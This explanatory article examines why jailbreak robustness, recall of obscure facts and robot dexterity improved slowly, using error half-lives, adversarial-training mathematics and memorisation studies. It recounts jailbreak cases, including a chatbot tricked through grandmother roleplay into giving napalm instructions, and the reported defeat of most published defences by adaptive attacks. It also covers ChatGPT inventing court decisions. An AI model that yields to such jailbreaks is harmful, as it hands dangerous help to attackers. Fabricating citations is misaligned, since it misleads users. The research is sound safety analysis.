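# AI Domains That Stayed Slow Despite Heavy Investment: Jailbreak Robustness, Obscure Facts and Robot Dexterity

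## What it means for a domain to stay slow

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, once failed at abstract puzzles, research mathematics and operating a desktop computer. They now score well on the standard tests of all three, and reached that level within a year or two of developers turning to each problem. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) commonly name three exceptions to this fast progress: users can still get models to give dangerous help, models still state falsehoods about obscure subjects, and robots still handle objects badly. Researchers disagree about why these three lagged. Some results from 2026 suggest that parts of at least two of them have begun to improve, so the claim that they "stayed slow" needs testing before anyone explains it.

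The general unevenness of AI abilities is called jaggedness. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as jagged to the extent that its pattern of strengths and weaknesses departs from the human one. The paper proposes measuring this by the spread of a model's scores across tasks, with each score expressed in standard deviations from the human average. Such a profile describes a model at one point in time. It can show a severe weakness in an area that nobody has yet tried to improve, which is little evidence of how hard improvement would be. Calling a domain slow also makes a claim about its progress over time and the effort spent on it.

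### How the systems learn

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, developers have the network predict each next word or word fragment in enormous amounts of text, and after every batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the word that actually followed more probable. Parametric knowledge is what the model can then recall from its weights alone, without search or documents. A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or refuse requests, so developers train it further on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many answers to a prompt, a scoring procedure rates them, and the algorithm makes the higher-scoring kind more likely. The score may come from a second model fitted to human preferences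 or from an automatic check, such as running code or comparing a final number with the known answer. Researchers call a score from an automatic check a verifiable reward. Morris and colleagues suggest that training on verifiable rewards may make models more jagged by promoting "hill-climbing against specific goals", though they offer this as something to investigate, not a finding.

A robot policy is the learned program that turns a robot's sensor readings, mostly camera images and joint positions, into movements. Developers often train one by imitation. A person controls the robot remotely (teleoperation) while a computer records the sensor readings and the person's commands, and a network learns to predict the commands from the readings. Many recent policies start from a model pretrained on images and text, so the network can match the words "blue cup" to the right part of an image before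 it learns to move the robot. Developers may add reinforcement learning, in which the robot attempts a task repeatedly and the training adjusts the network based on a success score. Much of that practice happens in simulation, where thousands of virtual robots can run at once without damaging hardware. The policy then has to handle real friction, weight and soft materials, which simulators reproduce only roughly.

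### One failure from each domain

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to prevent. The safeguards are refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, and monitoring. In 2023 users asked Clyde, a chatbot the messaging company Discord built on OpenAI's models, to play a dead grandmother who used to talk at bedtime about making napalm. Clyde played the part and described the process.

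A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. In 2023, two New York lawyers representing a passenger in an injury claim against the airline Avianca filed a brief that cited court decisions on a narrow point of aviation law. ChatGPT had invented the decisions and the quotations from them, and a federal judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

The third domain is dexterous manipulation, the handling of objects through fine, contact-rich control of fingers or grippers. In November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had nine leading language models control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and that the models racked five dishes across 90 dishwasher trials. They moved boxes by pressing them between the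 palms, never by closing the fingers. These were general models writing code to steer a robot, not policies trained to control hands, so the result is better evidence of how manipulation fails than of how good the best robots are.

### Three tests for a slow domain

A task area is a slow domain if it meets three conditions: it had a known gap, developers put substantial effort into closing that gap, and the gap persisted for years afterward.

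The gap must have been known, meaning that someone had documented the failure against a standard for what models should do. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) set the standard for its visual puzzles by paying members of the public to take the test and keeping only tasks that at least two people had solved. For jailbreaks, which have no such human baseline, the standard is the developer's own policy on what the model should refuse.

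Developers must also have worked specifically on closing the gap, and general spending on bigger models does not count by itself. Between 2020 and early 2024, developers scaled up their base language models by a factor of more than 10,000, but the best score on ARC-AGI-1, the predecessor of those puzzles, stayed around 34%, according to Chollet and colleagues. Over the same years, contests for the puzzles offered prizes of $20,000 to $100,000, which is very little by industry standards. The 2024 contest offered $1.1 million. Its best entry reached 55.5%, and shortly afterwards a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored between 76% and 88%, depending on how much computing power it used. The domain had mostly been neglected before the 2024 contest, so the years of little progress were not enough to call it slow. The same test applies to the three domains here. If developers never tried hard in one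 of them, that domain drops off the list and needs no deeper explanation.

Finally, the gap must have persisted despite the effort to close it. The relevant period starts when serious work starts, not when someone first reports the problem. In a fast domain, by contrast, a large gap mostly closed within about 18 months of attention. Many tasks fall between the two definitions, and a judgment that a domain is slow applies only as of the date it is made.

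### Average and worst case

Most benchmarks report an average, the share of a fixed list of tasks that a system gets right. Some uses depend instead on the worst case, the result on the input the system handles worst. The two can differ widely. Suppose a model wrongly complies with one harmful request in a thousand. Its average is 99.9%, yet someone who makes a thousand independent tries has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999^1000). Attackers also look for weak spots and reuse them, rather than choosing requests at random.

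Measures of consistency fall between the extremes. GPT-6.2 Astra, a model that OpenAI released in November 2026, answered 62.5% of the questions on a spreadsheet-analysis test correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Its average score on a single attempt could be anywhere from 62.5% to about 91%, with the highest value if the model was equally likely to get any question wrong. A legal benchmark in the same article is even stricter and gives zero to any submission with a material factual error, such as an invented citation.

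People tend to judge jailbreak resistance by its worst case and mathematics by its average, so a direct comparison of the two partly reflects that difference in measurement. Measurement can't fully explain the slow progress in robot dexterity, because the laundry result is a failure on any measure.

### The error half-life

To compare speeds across domains it helps to follow the errors and not the successes. A rise from 90% to 95% looks small beside a rise from 0% to 50%, but each cuts the errors by half. The error half-life is the time in which the remaining error rate falls by half. If the error shrinks by a constant proportion per month, then after time t it has gone from e0 to e1 = e0 × (1/2)^(t/h), where h is the half-life. Solving for h gives

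h = t × ln 2 / ln(e0/e1)

ARC-AGI-2 is a good worked example. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet and colleagues list a best score of 3.0% as of 14 May 2025. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, lists 92.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026 in its leaderboard, *Results*. The error fell from 97% to 7.5% in about 14 months. The natural logarithm of 97/7.5 is 2.56, and 14 × 0.693 / 2.56 gives a half-life of about 3.8 months.

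That half-life depends little on the starting point. Chollet and colleagues treat scores under 5% as noise, but starting from an error of 100% would still give 3.7 or 3.8 months. The end point matters more, since a final error of 10% would have given 4.3 months. The rate of improvement was also not constant. The best verified commercial model scored 37.6% in December 2025, according to ARC Prize (2025), which implies a half-life of about 11 months for the first half of the period and a little over two months for the second. A domain can therefore look slow for half a year and then improve quickly.

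By contrast, an error rate that fell from 40% to 30% over three years would have a half-life of about seven years. The formula also requires the same test at both dates, which is awkward where attackers invent new attacks in response to each defence.

### Two more fast cases

The research group Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025 with 50 research-level mathematics problems, of which the best models of the time solved only a few. In September 2026 OpenAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, against 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol two months earlier, according to The Next Web (2026). However, the problems had changed since launch. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) lists the GPT-5.6 Sol result under a second version with 41 private problems. The gap closed fast, but its exact speed is not worth computing. A half-life from launch to September would mix two tests, and on the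 second version alone the gain from 83.0% to 97.6% amounts to about six problems.

The calculation is cleaner for computer use. OSWorld tests models on everyday tasks on a real desktop, then checks whether the files and settings end up as they should. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a rise in success rates from roughly 12% to 66.3%, within six percentage points of human performance. On OSWorld-Verified, the version whose maintainers check the results, the best score for a model working from the screen alone rose from 43.9% in late July 2025 to 86.0% on 1 August 2026, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a software vendor's copy of the official table. The error rate fell from 56.1% to 14.0%, halving twice in about a year, which gives a half-life of about six months.

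Those chores are short. *OSWorld2.0* (Yuan, 2026) introduced 108 longer ones, which take a person a median of about 1.6 hours and a model more than 300 actions on average, compared with about 30 for the earlier chores. OpenAI reports a score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on the new set, but this is partial credit, the share of intermediate checkpoints the model reached. The share of chores finished outright is far lower. Steel, a vendor that compiles the results, reports that Claude Opus 5 earned 68.3% partial credit and completed 31.4% of the chores in a run by Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark. Anthropic reports 41.7% completion for its later Claude Fable 5.1, but on tasks and grading that it had modified. Progress in computer use has therefore been fast on short chores, but whether it will be fast on long ones is still an open question.

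### Why scores can overstate closure

A high score deserves less weight if the scoring is generous or checks only the end state. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) split more than 300 computer tasks into about 2,800 subgoals and used language models to judge each subgoal. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on this test, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld, which checks the final result.

A model's score also depends on the software around it. ARC-AGI-3, the interactive successor to the puzzles above, tests models on small games without explaining the rules. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that one model's score tripled when it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress its history. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard set-up, while the foundation's main results list shows 99.95% for the same model. A set-up can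 understate a model's ability as easily as overstate it, so two scores from different set-ups are not evidence of a trend.

Models can also fit a test without gaining the skill it is meant to measure. Contestants on ARC-AGI-1 saw an estimated 10,000 scores from the same 100 hidden tasks over four years, and Chollet and colleagues warn that entries may have adapted to those specific tasks. Contamination, where test questions appear in the training data, can raise a language model's score.

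Even a valid score measures performance only on its own test. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 had scores of 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. In robotics, Stanford HAI contrasts an 89.4% success rate on RLBench, a simulated manipulation test, with 12% on household tasks. Progress in the fast cases is therefore fast on particular tests, and comparisons with jailbreaks, hallucinations or robot hands should apply the same standard of proof to both sides.

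### Five explanations

Researchers and commentators have offered five main accounts of why some gaps last.

- Someone is working to keep the gap open: attackers study each defence and change their methods in response.
- The data are missing, because the facts or movements in question appear too rarely, or not at all, in anything developers can train on.
- Checking is costly, and reinforcement learning advances fastest where a computer can mark an answer right or wrong cheaply.
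- People judge these domains by rare failures, so a system can improve a great deal on average and still fall short.
- Developers aimed their effort elsewhere, at goals that paid better or that conflicted with closing the gap.

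## The case that an adapting attacker keeps the gap open

Developers who train a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests have opponents who write new requests to exploit whatever weaknesses remain. These people can study each new safeguard and share the requests that still get through. The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, by contrast, stayed the same while developers worked on them. Nobody added puzzles aimed at the latest model's mistakes, so developers kept every gain they made.

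The developer also has to block every input that would draw out a harmful answer, while the attacker needs only one and picks it after the developer has finished. If this is right, jailbreaks can persist even when developers work on them as hard and as well as they work on mathematics. The argument applies only to jailbreaks, because nobody changes obscure facts to make a chatbot fail or rearranges objects to make a robot hand fail.

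### Robust training as a min-max problem

Researchers worked out the mathematics of this contest on image classifiers, networks that assign each picture to a category such as "cat" or "truck". Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defender's task as

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, θ is the network's weights, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The attacker adds a change δ to the image, chosen from the set S of permitted changes. In the most common version of the test, no colour value in any pixel may change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which people can rarely see. E is the average over all the images the network might be given.

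The inner part, "max over δ in S", finds the permitted change that raises the network's loss most on each image. The outer part, "min over θ", finds the weights that make this worst-case loss as small as possible on average. Ordinary training leaves out δ and minimises the loss on unaltered images. The order gives the attacker an advantage, because the attacker chooses δ after the defender has fixed the weights, and the worst δ depends on the weights.

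Adversarial training follows the formula directly. At each step, the training program searches for the most damaging permitted change to each image, then adjusts the weights so the network classifies the altered image correctly. With this search, each step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary training step, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

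If training brought the value of the whole formula close to zero, no permitted change would fool the network. Mądry and colleagues considered this guarantee the main attraction of the approach. But nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly. Each tiny photograph in CIFAR-10, the standard collection of test images, is made up of 3,072 colour values. If every value can move up or down by as many as 8 steps, a single photograph has around 10^3,780 permitted versions. A program can search for versions that fool the network, but it can't check them all. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that any measured robustness is therefore only an upper bound, since a better search might find failures that the first one missed.

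### A decade of defences for image classifiers

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to change a network's answer. The same altered image often fooled other networks that had a different number of layers or were trained on different photographs. Training on such images was an obvious remedy, but at first it took too much computing power to be practical, according to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). No model at the time both resisted these attacks and kept top accuracy on unaltered images.

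Many defences followed, and many failed once someone who knew how they worked tested them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on an effect that hid the network's weak points from the usual attack programs without removing them, and an attacker who understood this could get around it. The paper appeared at a conference three months after ICLR, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023).

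Researchers concluded that a defence needs an adaptive evaluation, in which someone studies the defence and designs an attack for it. These tests take a lot of time and no two are alike, so RobustBench, a public leaderboard of image defences, runs one standard suite of attack programs on every entry and invites outsiders to submit stronger tests. Almost all defences did worse against even the standard suite than their original publications had reported, according to *RobustBench*. Four of the 98 defences on its CIFAR-10 list classify less than 2% of images correctly under attack, compared with none for a network with no defence.

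Adversarial training held up better. Mądry and colleagues reported 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, meaning that their network still classified 46% of the test images correctly under their strongest attack, and they concluded that "secure neural networks are within reach". RobustBench later measured 44.04% for their method. Its list, as of April 2026, gives this record:

| Date of entry | Best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
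|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 59.53% |
| October 2020 | 65.87% |
| March 2021 | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 71.07% |
| 2024 (still first in April 2026) | 73.71% |

Between spring 2018 and summer 2024 the error fell from 56.0% to 26.3%, a half-life of about 5.7 years, compared with 3.8 months for ARC-AGI-2. Progress also slowed, with a half-life of about three and a half years up to October 2020 and about ten years after that. On the harder CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, the best entry on RobustBench reaches only 42.66% accuracy.

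General progress in image recognition did not make classifiers robust to attack. In 2019, the best ordinary classifier got 99.37% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images right, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) notes that an attacker could often reduce a classifier with superhuman accuracy to random guessing, and calls robustness a measure of progress "orthogonal to performance".

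Robustness also reduces everyday accuracy. Bunzel finds that the ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks average 93.65% on unaltered images, while the best ordinary network reaches 99.5%. The robust networks therefore make about 13 times as many mistakes when nobody is attacking. A defender with legitimate users can't choose a defence only by how well it stops attacks.

### How much of this did attackers cause?

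The effort behind this record was large by academic standards. RobustBench counted more than 2,000 papers on the subject by late 2020. Industry was less interested. *Ares* (2022) cites a survey in which most organisations knew about adversarial examples but had no tools to deal with them, and one respondent said the threat "looks futuristic". The standstill since 2024 is weaker evidence of difficulty than the record from earlier years. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks the 2024 network first, but the 98 defences that Bunzel took from the leaderboard include none from after 2024, and many researchers had moved on to language models by then.

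The attackers in this record adapted only in a limited sense. RobustBench's programs compute new changes to the inputs for each network, but the programs themselves date from 2020. Outsiders lowered some scores with re-tests designed for particular defences. One re-test took a claimed 75.28% down to 73.10%, which dropped that network from first place, and another cut a 2021 defence from 71.28% to 64.20%. But for most of the leading entries, the standard programs already gave the lowest known score or came within half a point of it. Since 2020, then, defenders have mostly struggled against attacks whose methods they knew in advance. Those attacks were hard to defend against because they could use the worst of an enormous number of inputs.

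Salvatore and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to the networks themselves. They generated images that a network confidently assigned to one category, such as "cat", and measured how many independent directions those images varied in. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, they varied in about 3,060 of a possible 3,072 directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a single category. The images that the network classifies as cats therefore fill almost the whole space of possible images, and some of them lie very close to any given picture of a dog. Across 18 networks, the images varied in fewer directions when the network was more robust. A simplified geometric model supports the explanation, but this correlation does not prove the cause. If the explanation is right, attackers only expose errors that the network was already making, and they would find few in a network that categorized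 images as people do.

### What human-level robustness would cost

If bigger networks and more data could close the gap, the slow record might only reflect small budgets. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by fitting a scaling law, an equation that predicts a network's loss from its size and its training data. For training images of ideal quality, their equation reduces to

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + C

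N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The other letters are constants fitted to the results of training runs, which covered eight network sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, and up to 100 million computer-generated images. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but C remains however much a developer spends. The full equation has extra terms for image quality.

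The fitted equation helped Bartoldson and colleagues find more efficient training settings, which they used to set the 73.71% record. It also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, close to their estimate of human performance. Reaching that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end chips of the time. Their record network took a little over 10^21, nearly a billion times fewer. An extrapolation that long, from one family of networks, can't be accurate, but it is convincing evidence that developers won't reach human level by scaling up the 2024 methods. Bartoldson and colleagues look to better training algorithms and network designs instead.

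The 90% ceiling is partly due to invalid images in the test. Three members of the research team tried to label the 2,629 attacked images that the record network had got wrong. Their average accuracy on the full test was 90.46%, assuming people would get all the other images right. With GPT-4 as a fourth judge, the team classed 727 of the images as invalid because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or turned it into something else. Without those images, the network's score rises from 73.71% to 79.49%.

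So some of the remaining error is not something a defence should fix. If people's error rate of about 9.5% is the true floor, and was also the floor in 2018, the error above it had a half-life of about 4.2 years, which is still around 13 times as long as for ARC-AGI-2.

### Carlini's argument about language models

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that language models are harder to defend against attackers than image classifiers. They call the image problem a "toy" and reason that researchers who could not solve it have little hope of solving a larger and vaguer one. One of the colleagues, Nicholas Carlini, is a security researcher at Anthropic who was already testing defences when the field was working on image classifiers.

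The problem is harder to define for chatbots because two terms of the min-max formula no longer have a clear meaning. An image classifier fails when it gives the wrong label, but there is no agreed L for chatbots because "harmful" has no formal definition and non-experts struggle to judge whether a model's instructions for building a weapon would work. The set S also has no limits, since a chatbot should withhold certain instructions whatever the user types. Image researchers restrict the changes an attacker can make because replacing the cat with a dog would make "dog" the right answer.

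Jailbreak robustness is hard to achieve because adversarial training needs a program that can find the worst input, and automated search works much less well on text than on images. Human experts still find failures that the programs miss, so developers end up training mainly against attacks they have already seen.

Jailbreak robustness is also hard to measure. Researchers usually use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and many of these judges count anything other than a refusal as a success for the attacker, even when the answer is useless. A defence that filters answers with a model similar to the judge can look better than it is, because it removes the answers the judge would have marked as harmful and so scores almost perfectly. Companies also update their models without saying so, which leaves researchers unsure whether they are testing the same system twice.

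Rando and colleagues note that the original evaluations overestimated how robust some language-model defences were. In 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found the same problem more widely when they re-tested published defences with attacks adapted to each one and got past most of them.

This argument is in tension with itself, because nobody can show that robustness has stood still if nobody can measure it reliably. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may well be harder to attack on average, but say that worst-case security has "barely improved". That judgment dates from early 2025, and only tests of safeguards on deployed models can settle whether it still holds. The researchers also consider whether jailbreaks are the easier problem, since a model only has to avoid certain outputs and doesn't have to find a right answer. They reply that dangerous knowledge can be expressed in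 so many ways that it is hard to define, or check, what it means for a model never to produce it.

### Defenders adapt too

Academic tests tend to give the attacker unlimited attempts and full knowledge of the defence. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can deny attackers both. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) recommends treating a model like any other large program whose faults nobody fully understands, and applying established security practices to the system around it. For a chatbot, these could include monitoring, limits on the number of attempts, and bans.

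Suppose again that a model wrongly complies with one harmful request in a thousand. If the company bans each account after 20 such requests, an attacker's chance of success per account is about 2% (1 − 0.999^20), compared with 63% for a thousand tries. More generally, an attacker who succeeds with probability p on each try needs 1/p tries on average. If each try costs c dollars, including the value of the attacker's time and new accounts, one harmful answer costs an average of c/p. The company can double that cost by halving p or doubling c, and it deters a rational attacker once the cost exceeds what the answer is worth.

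The calculation fails when the tries are not independent. After one person finds a universal jailbreak, a reusable input that works on most harmful requests in a domain, everyone who receives a copy can use it with p close to 1 and almost no effort. The company then has to detect and block it before it spreads. Limits and bans also don't protect a model whose weights anyone can download, because the attacker needs no account and can retrain the model. Rando and colleagues add that layered and secret defences protect users but make it harder for outsiders to find out how well those defences work.

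Email spam is a well-known case of an adversarial contest that settled at a tolerable level. Spammers have spent decades rewording their messages to get past filters, and operators have kept updating the filters using messages that users report. Some spam still arrives, and genuine messages sometimes land in the junk folder, but email remains usable. Payment fraud is similar. Banks accept some losses because a system strict enough to stop all fraud would also reject too many honest customers. Attackers kept adapting in both cases, so adaptation alone does not keep open a gap that matters to users.

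A single jailbreak can do more harm than a missed spam message, and the defender is less likely to hear about it quickly. A missed spam message wastes a few seconds, and the recipient can report it. A bank can often refund a stolen payment after the customer complains. Someone who gets usable instructions for a biological weapon out of a chatbot has no reason to tell the company, and the company can't take the instructions back. Developers could tolerate some failures involving insults or minor rule-breaking, as email providers do with spam. For weapons they want a failure rate close to zero, and an attacker who keeps searching can keep them from reaching it.

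## The case that the training data are missing

Obscure facts and robot dexterity have no attackers working against them, so their slow progress needs another explanation. The simplest is that developers have too little training data. A model can practise arithmetic on computer-generated problems, and the practice helps because the same rules apply to every problem. No rule connects a person's name to their birthday, so a model can only learn the date from text that states it. Training data for robots are also scarce. The web has plenty of text and video about folding towels but hardly any recordings of the motor commands that make a robot fold one.

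If this explanation is right, bigger models and better algorithms won't quickly close the gap in obscure facts or robot dexterity, because people first have to write the facts down often enough and record the movements.

### Accuracy rises with repetition

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) measured how a model's accuracy depends on how often its training text mentions a fact. For each trivia question, a program counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of questions correctly when about 10 documents mentioned the pair, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did. These counts overstate how often the training text gives the answer. The researchers read a sample of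 300 matching documents, and only a third contained enough information to answer the question.

People who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them did best on questions about the rarest facts, so those questions are probably not harder in themselves. Kandpal and colleagues also tested the cause directly by training a model with 4.8 billion weights, then training it again from scratch without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had many relevant documents in the original training data. Both models did badly on questions that had few.

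Making a model larger helps, but slowly. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time its size grew by the same factor. If that trend continued, a model would need more than 10^18 weights to match human accuracy, about six million times as many as BLOOM. The introduction to the same paper gives 10^15, so the exact figure means little. The extrapolation also assumes that only size changes, and developers have since changed much else about how they train models.

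The paper's evidence on collecting more text supports this view better. Kandpal and colleagues compared five large text collections that different teams had assembled in different ways. The same facts tended to be common, and the same facts rare, in all five, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. A developer who buys another collection therefore mostly gets more text about facts the model already knows.

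### How many facts fit in a model

Models might also miss rare facts because they have no capacity left to store them. Researchers measure this capacity in bits per parameter (weight). One bit settles one yes-or-no question, so identifying one university among 300 equally likely ones takes log2(300), or about 8.2, bits.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models on biographies of invented people. Each person's details were chosen at random, so the models could not infer them from anything else. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings instead, measured how much the model helped to compress them, and got about 3.6 bits per parameter. A similar experiment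 in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave only about 0.8, so the number of bits per parameter depends a good deal on the set-up.

The number of facts that a model can hold is the number of weights, times the bits per weight, divided by the bits per fact. Each person in the invented biographies has a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and gender. Together these take 47.6 bits, or about 8 bits per fact. A model with a trillion weights that stores 2 bits in each could then hold 10^12 × 2 / 8 = 250 billion facts. Other conditions give other totals:

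| Training conditions | Bits per weight | Facts in a trillion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 3.6 | 450 billion |
| Each fact presented 1,000 times | 2 | 250 billion |
| Each fact presented 100 times | 1 | 125 billion |
| Each fact presented 100 times, among seven times as much useless text | 0.05 | About 6 billion |

Real facts usually take more than 8 bits, partly because the model also has to store the names. At 100 bits per fact, the estimate falls from 250 billion facts to 20 billion. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a less optimistic 2024 estimate that storing everything in Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take about a trillion weights and 100 passes through the data.

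The table suggests that repetition and clean data, both of which developers can improve, matter at least as much as model size. In the experiment with useless text, Allen-Zhu and Li added a marker to the start of every useful passage, similar to the site name on a web page, and the loss of capacity shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. They also had a language model rewrite each biography 40 times, which hardly reduced capacity. A developer could likewise rewrite a document that states a rare fact, so one document may be enough if the developer pays for the extra training. Doing this for the whole long tail of rare facts would multiply the cost of training, and it can't help with facts that nobody has written down.

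### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that some pretrained models will state falsehoods even if their training text contains no errors. The proof applies to facts that a model can't work out from other facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday.

The argument starts from an old statistical estimate. If 20 of a birdwatcher's first 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Likewise, if 20% of the statements in the training text state a fact that appears nowhere else in it, about 20% of true statements of that kind in future text will be new to the model.

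The proof also assumes that the model is calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if the statements it produces with a given probability have that same probability, on average, in real text. Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration because it rewards matching the frequencies of real text.

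So if 20% of real statements are new, a calibrated model also spends about 20% of its output on statements outside its training text. The model has no way to tell which of these are true, and there are far more false ones, so nearly all of that 20% is false. In its simplest form, the bound is

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 × F/H − 7/√n

M is the share of training statements whose fact appears only once, n is the number of training statements, and F and H are the numbers of possible true and false statements of that kind. The bound holds for at least 99% of randomly drawn training sets.

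If a model is trained on a million statements about people's lunches, and 200,000 of them give a fact that appears nowhere else, M is 0.2. If there are a million possible false statements for every true one, the third term is 0.0003, and the last term is 0.007. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore get at least 19.3% of its statements about lunches wrong. With a miscalibration of 0.1, the minimum drops to 9.3%. With 0.2, it falls below zero, so the bound no longer guarantees any errors.

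The simple formula also fails for birthdays, because there are only 364 wrong dates for each right one and the third term alone is therefore 0.82. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the argument to birthdays, direct questions and answers of "I don't know". If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, they expect a pretrained model to give false answers about at least 20% of birthdays.

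Kalai and Vempala caution that hallucination is not inevitable, because developers can make a model less calibrated after pretraining. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested this by shifting a model's probabilities towards facts it had learned well, which reduced hallucination. But Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove under similar assumptions that any model which makes statements outside its training data will very probably make false ones, whether or not it is calibrated. They also show that more training data can't fix this as long as the model keeps making such statements. A model that repeated only what it had read, and otherwise said "I don't know", would avoid the problem, so missing data alone doesn't explain why a model answers when it lacks the knowledge.

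The proof also doesn't cover facts that appear several times in the training data. Kalai and Vempala point out that published papers usually appear in many places online, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent references. Many court decisions probably appear in many places too, so missing data is a weak explanation for the fake decisions that ChatGPT invented in the Avianca case.

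### Stored facts that models fail to recall

A model can answer a question wrongly even if it has learned the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested storage and recall separately for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the original passage up to the point where the answer appears and had it supply the answer. To test recall, they asked ordinary questions without the passage. Some questions were reversed, for example asking which band first played at a certain club instead of where the band first played.

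GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. When they had to answer immediately, they failed to recall 26–34% of the facts, and they still failed on 11–12% when they could reason first. For Gemini 3 Pro, most of the difference between popular and rare facts was in recall:

| Gemini 3 Pro | Most-viewed fifth of pages | Least-viewed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 84.6% | 63.3% |

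This is the best evidence against the missing-data view of facts, because collecting more text does little to help with a fact the model has already stored. Smaller models did lack many of the facts. Google's Gemma 3 failed to store 85% of them at 1 billion weights and 23% at 27 billion, so the bottleneck seems to have moved away from storage as models grew.

The test makes the gap look somewhat wider than it is. A model gets credit for storing a fact if it passes either of two tasks, but credit for recalling it only if it answers all four questions correctly. The surrounding passage may also help a model guess, although Calderon and colleagues tried to leave out guessable facts. Still, part of the gap is real, since GPT-5 missed about 17% of its stored facts even on questions in the original direction.

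Wikipedia is also a favourable source. Few people read its least-viewed pages, but other websites copy them and developers deliberately train on Wikipedia. A fact from the minutes of a single town meeting is much rarer. Calderon and colleagues say their findings may not extend beyond Wikipedia.

Training can improve recall without adding facts. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward three models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, for answering factual questions correctly. When tested on different facts from the ones in training, the models improved their accuracy by an average of about 27% in relative terms. On one set of questions, a Llama model went from 30% to 46%. The original models could usually produce the same answers if they had 256 tries, so the training mostly made the right answer more likely to come first.

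The method did not help on SimpleQA, a set of questions chosen to be difficult, where all three models stayed between about 4% and 5%. Perhaps models of that size had never stored those facts, which would support the missing-data view. Or they may have produced the right answer too rarely for the training to reward it, which would count against that view.

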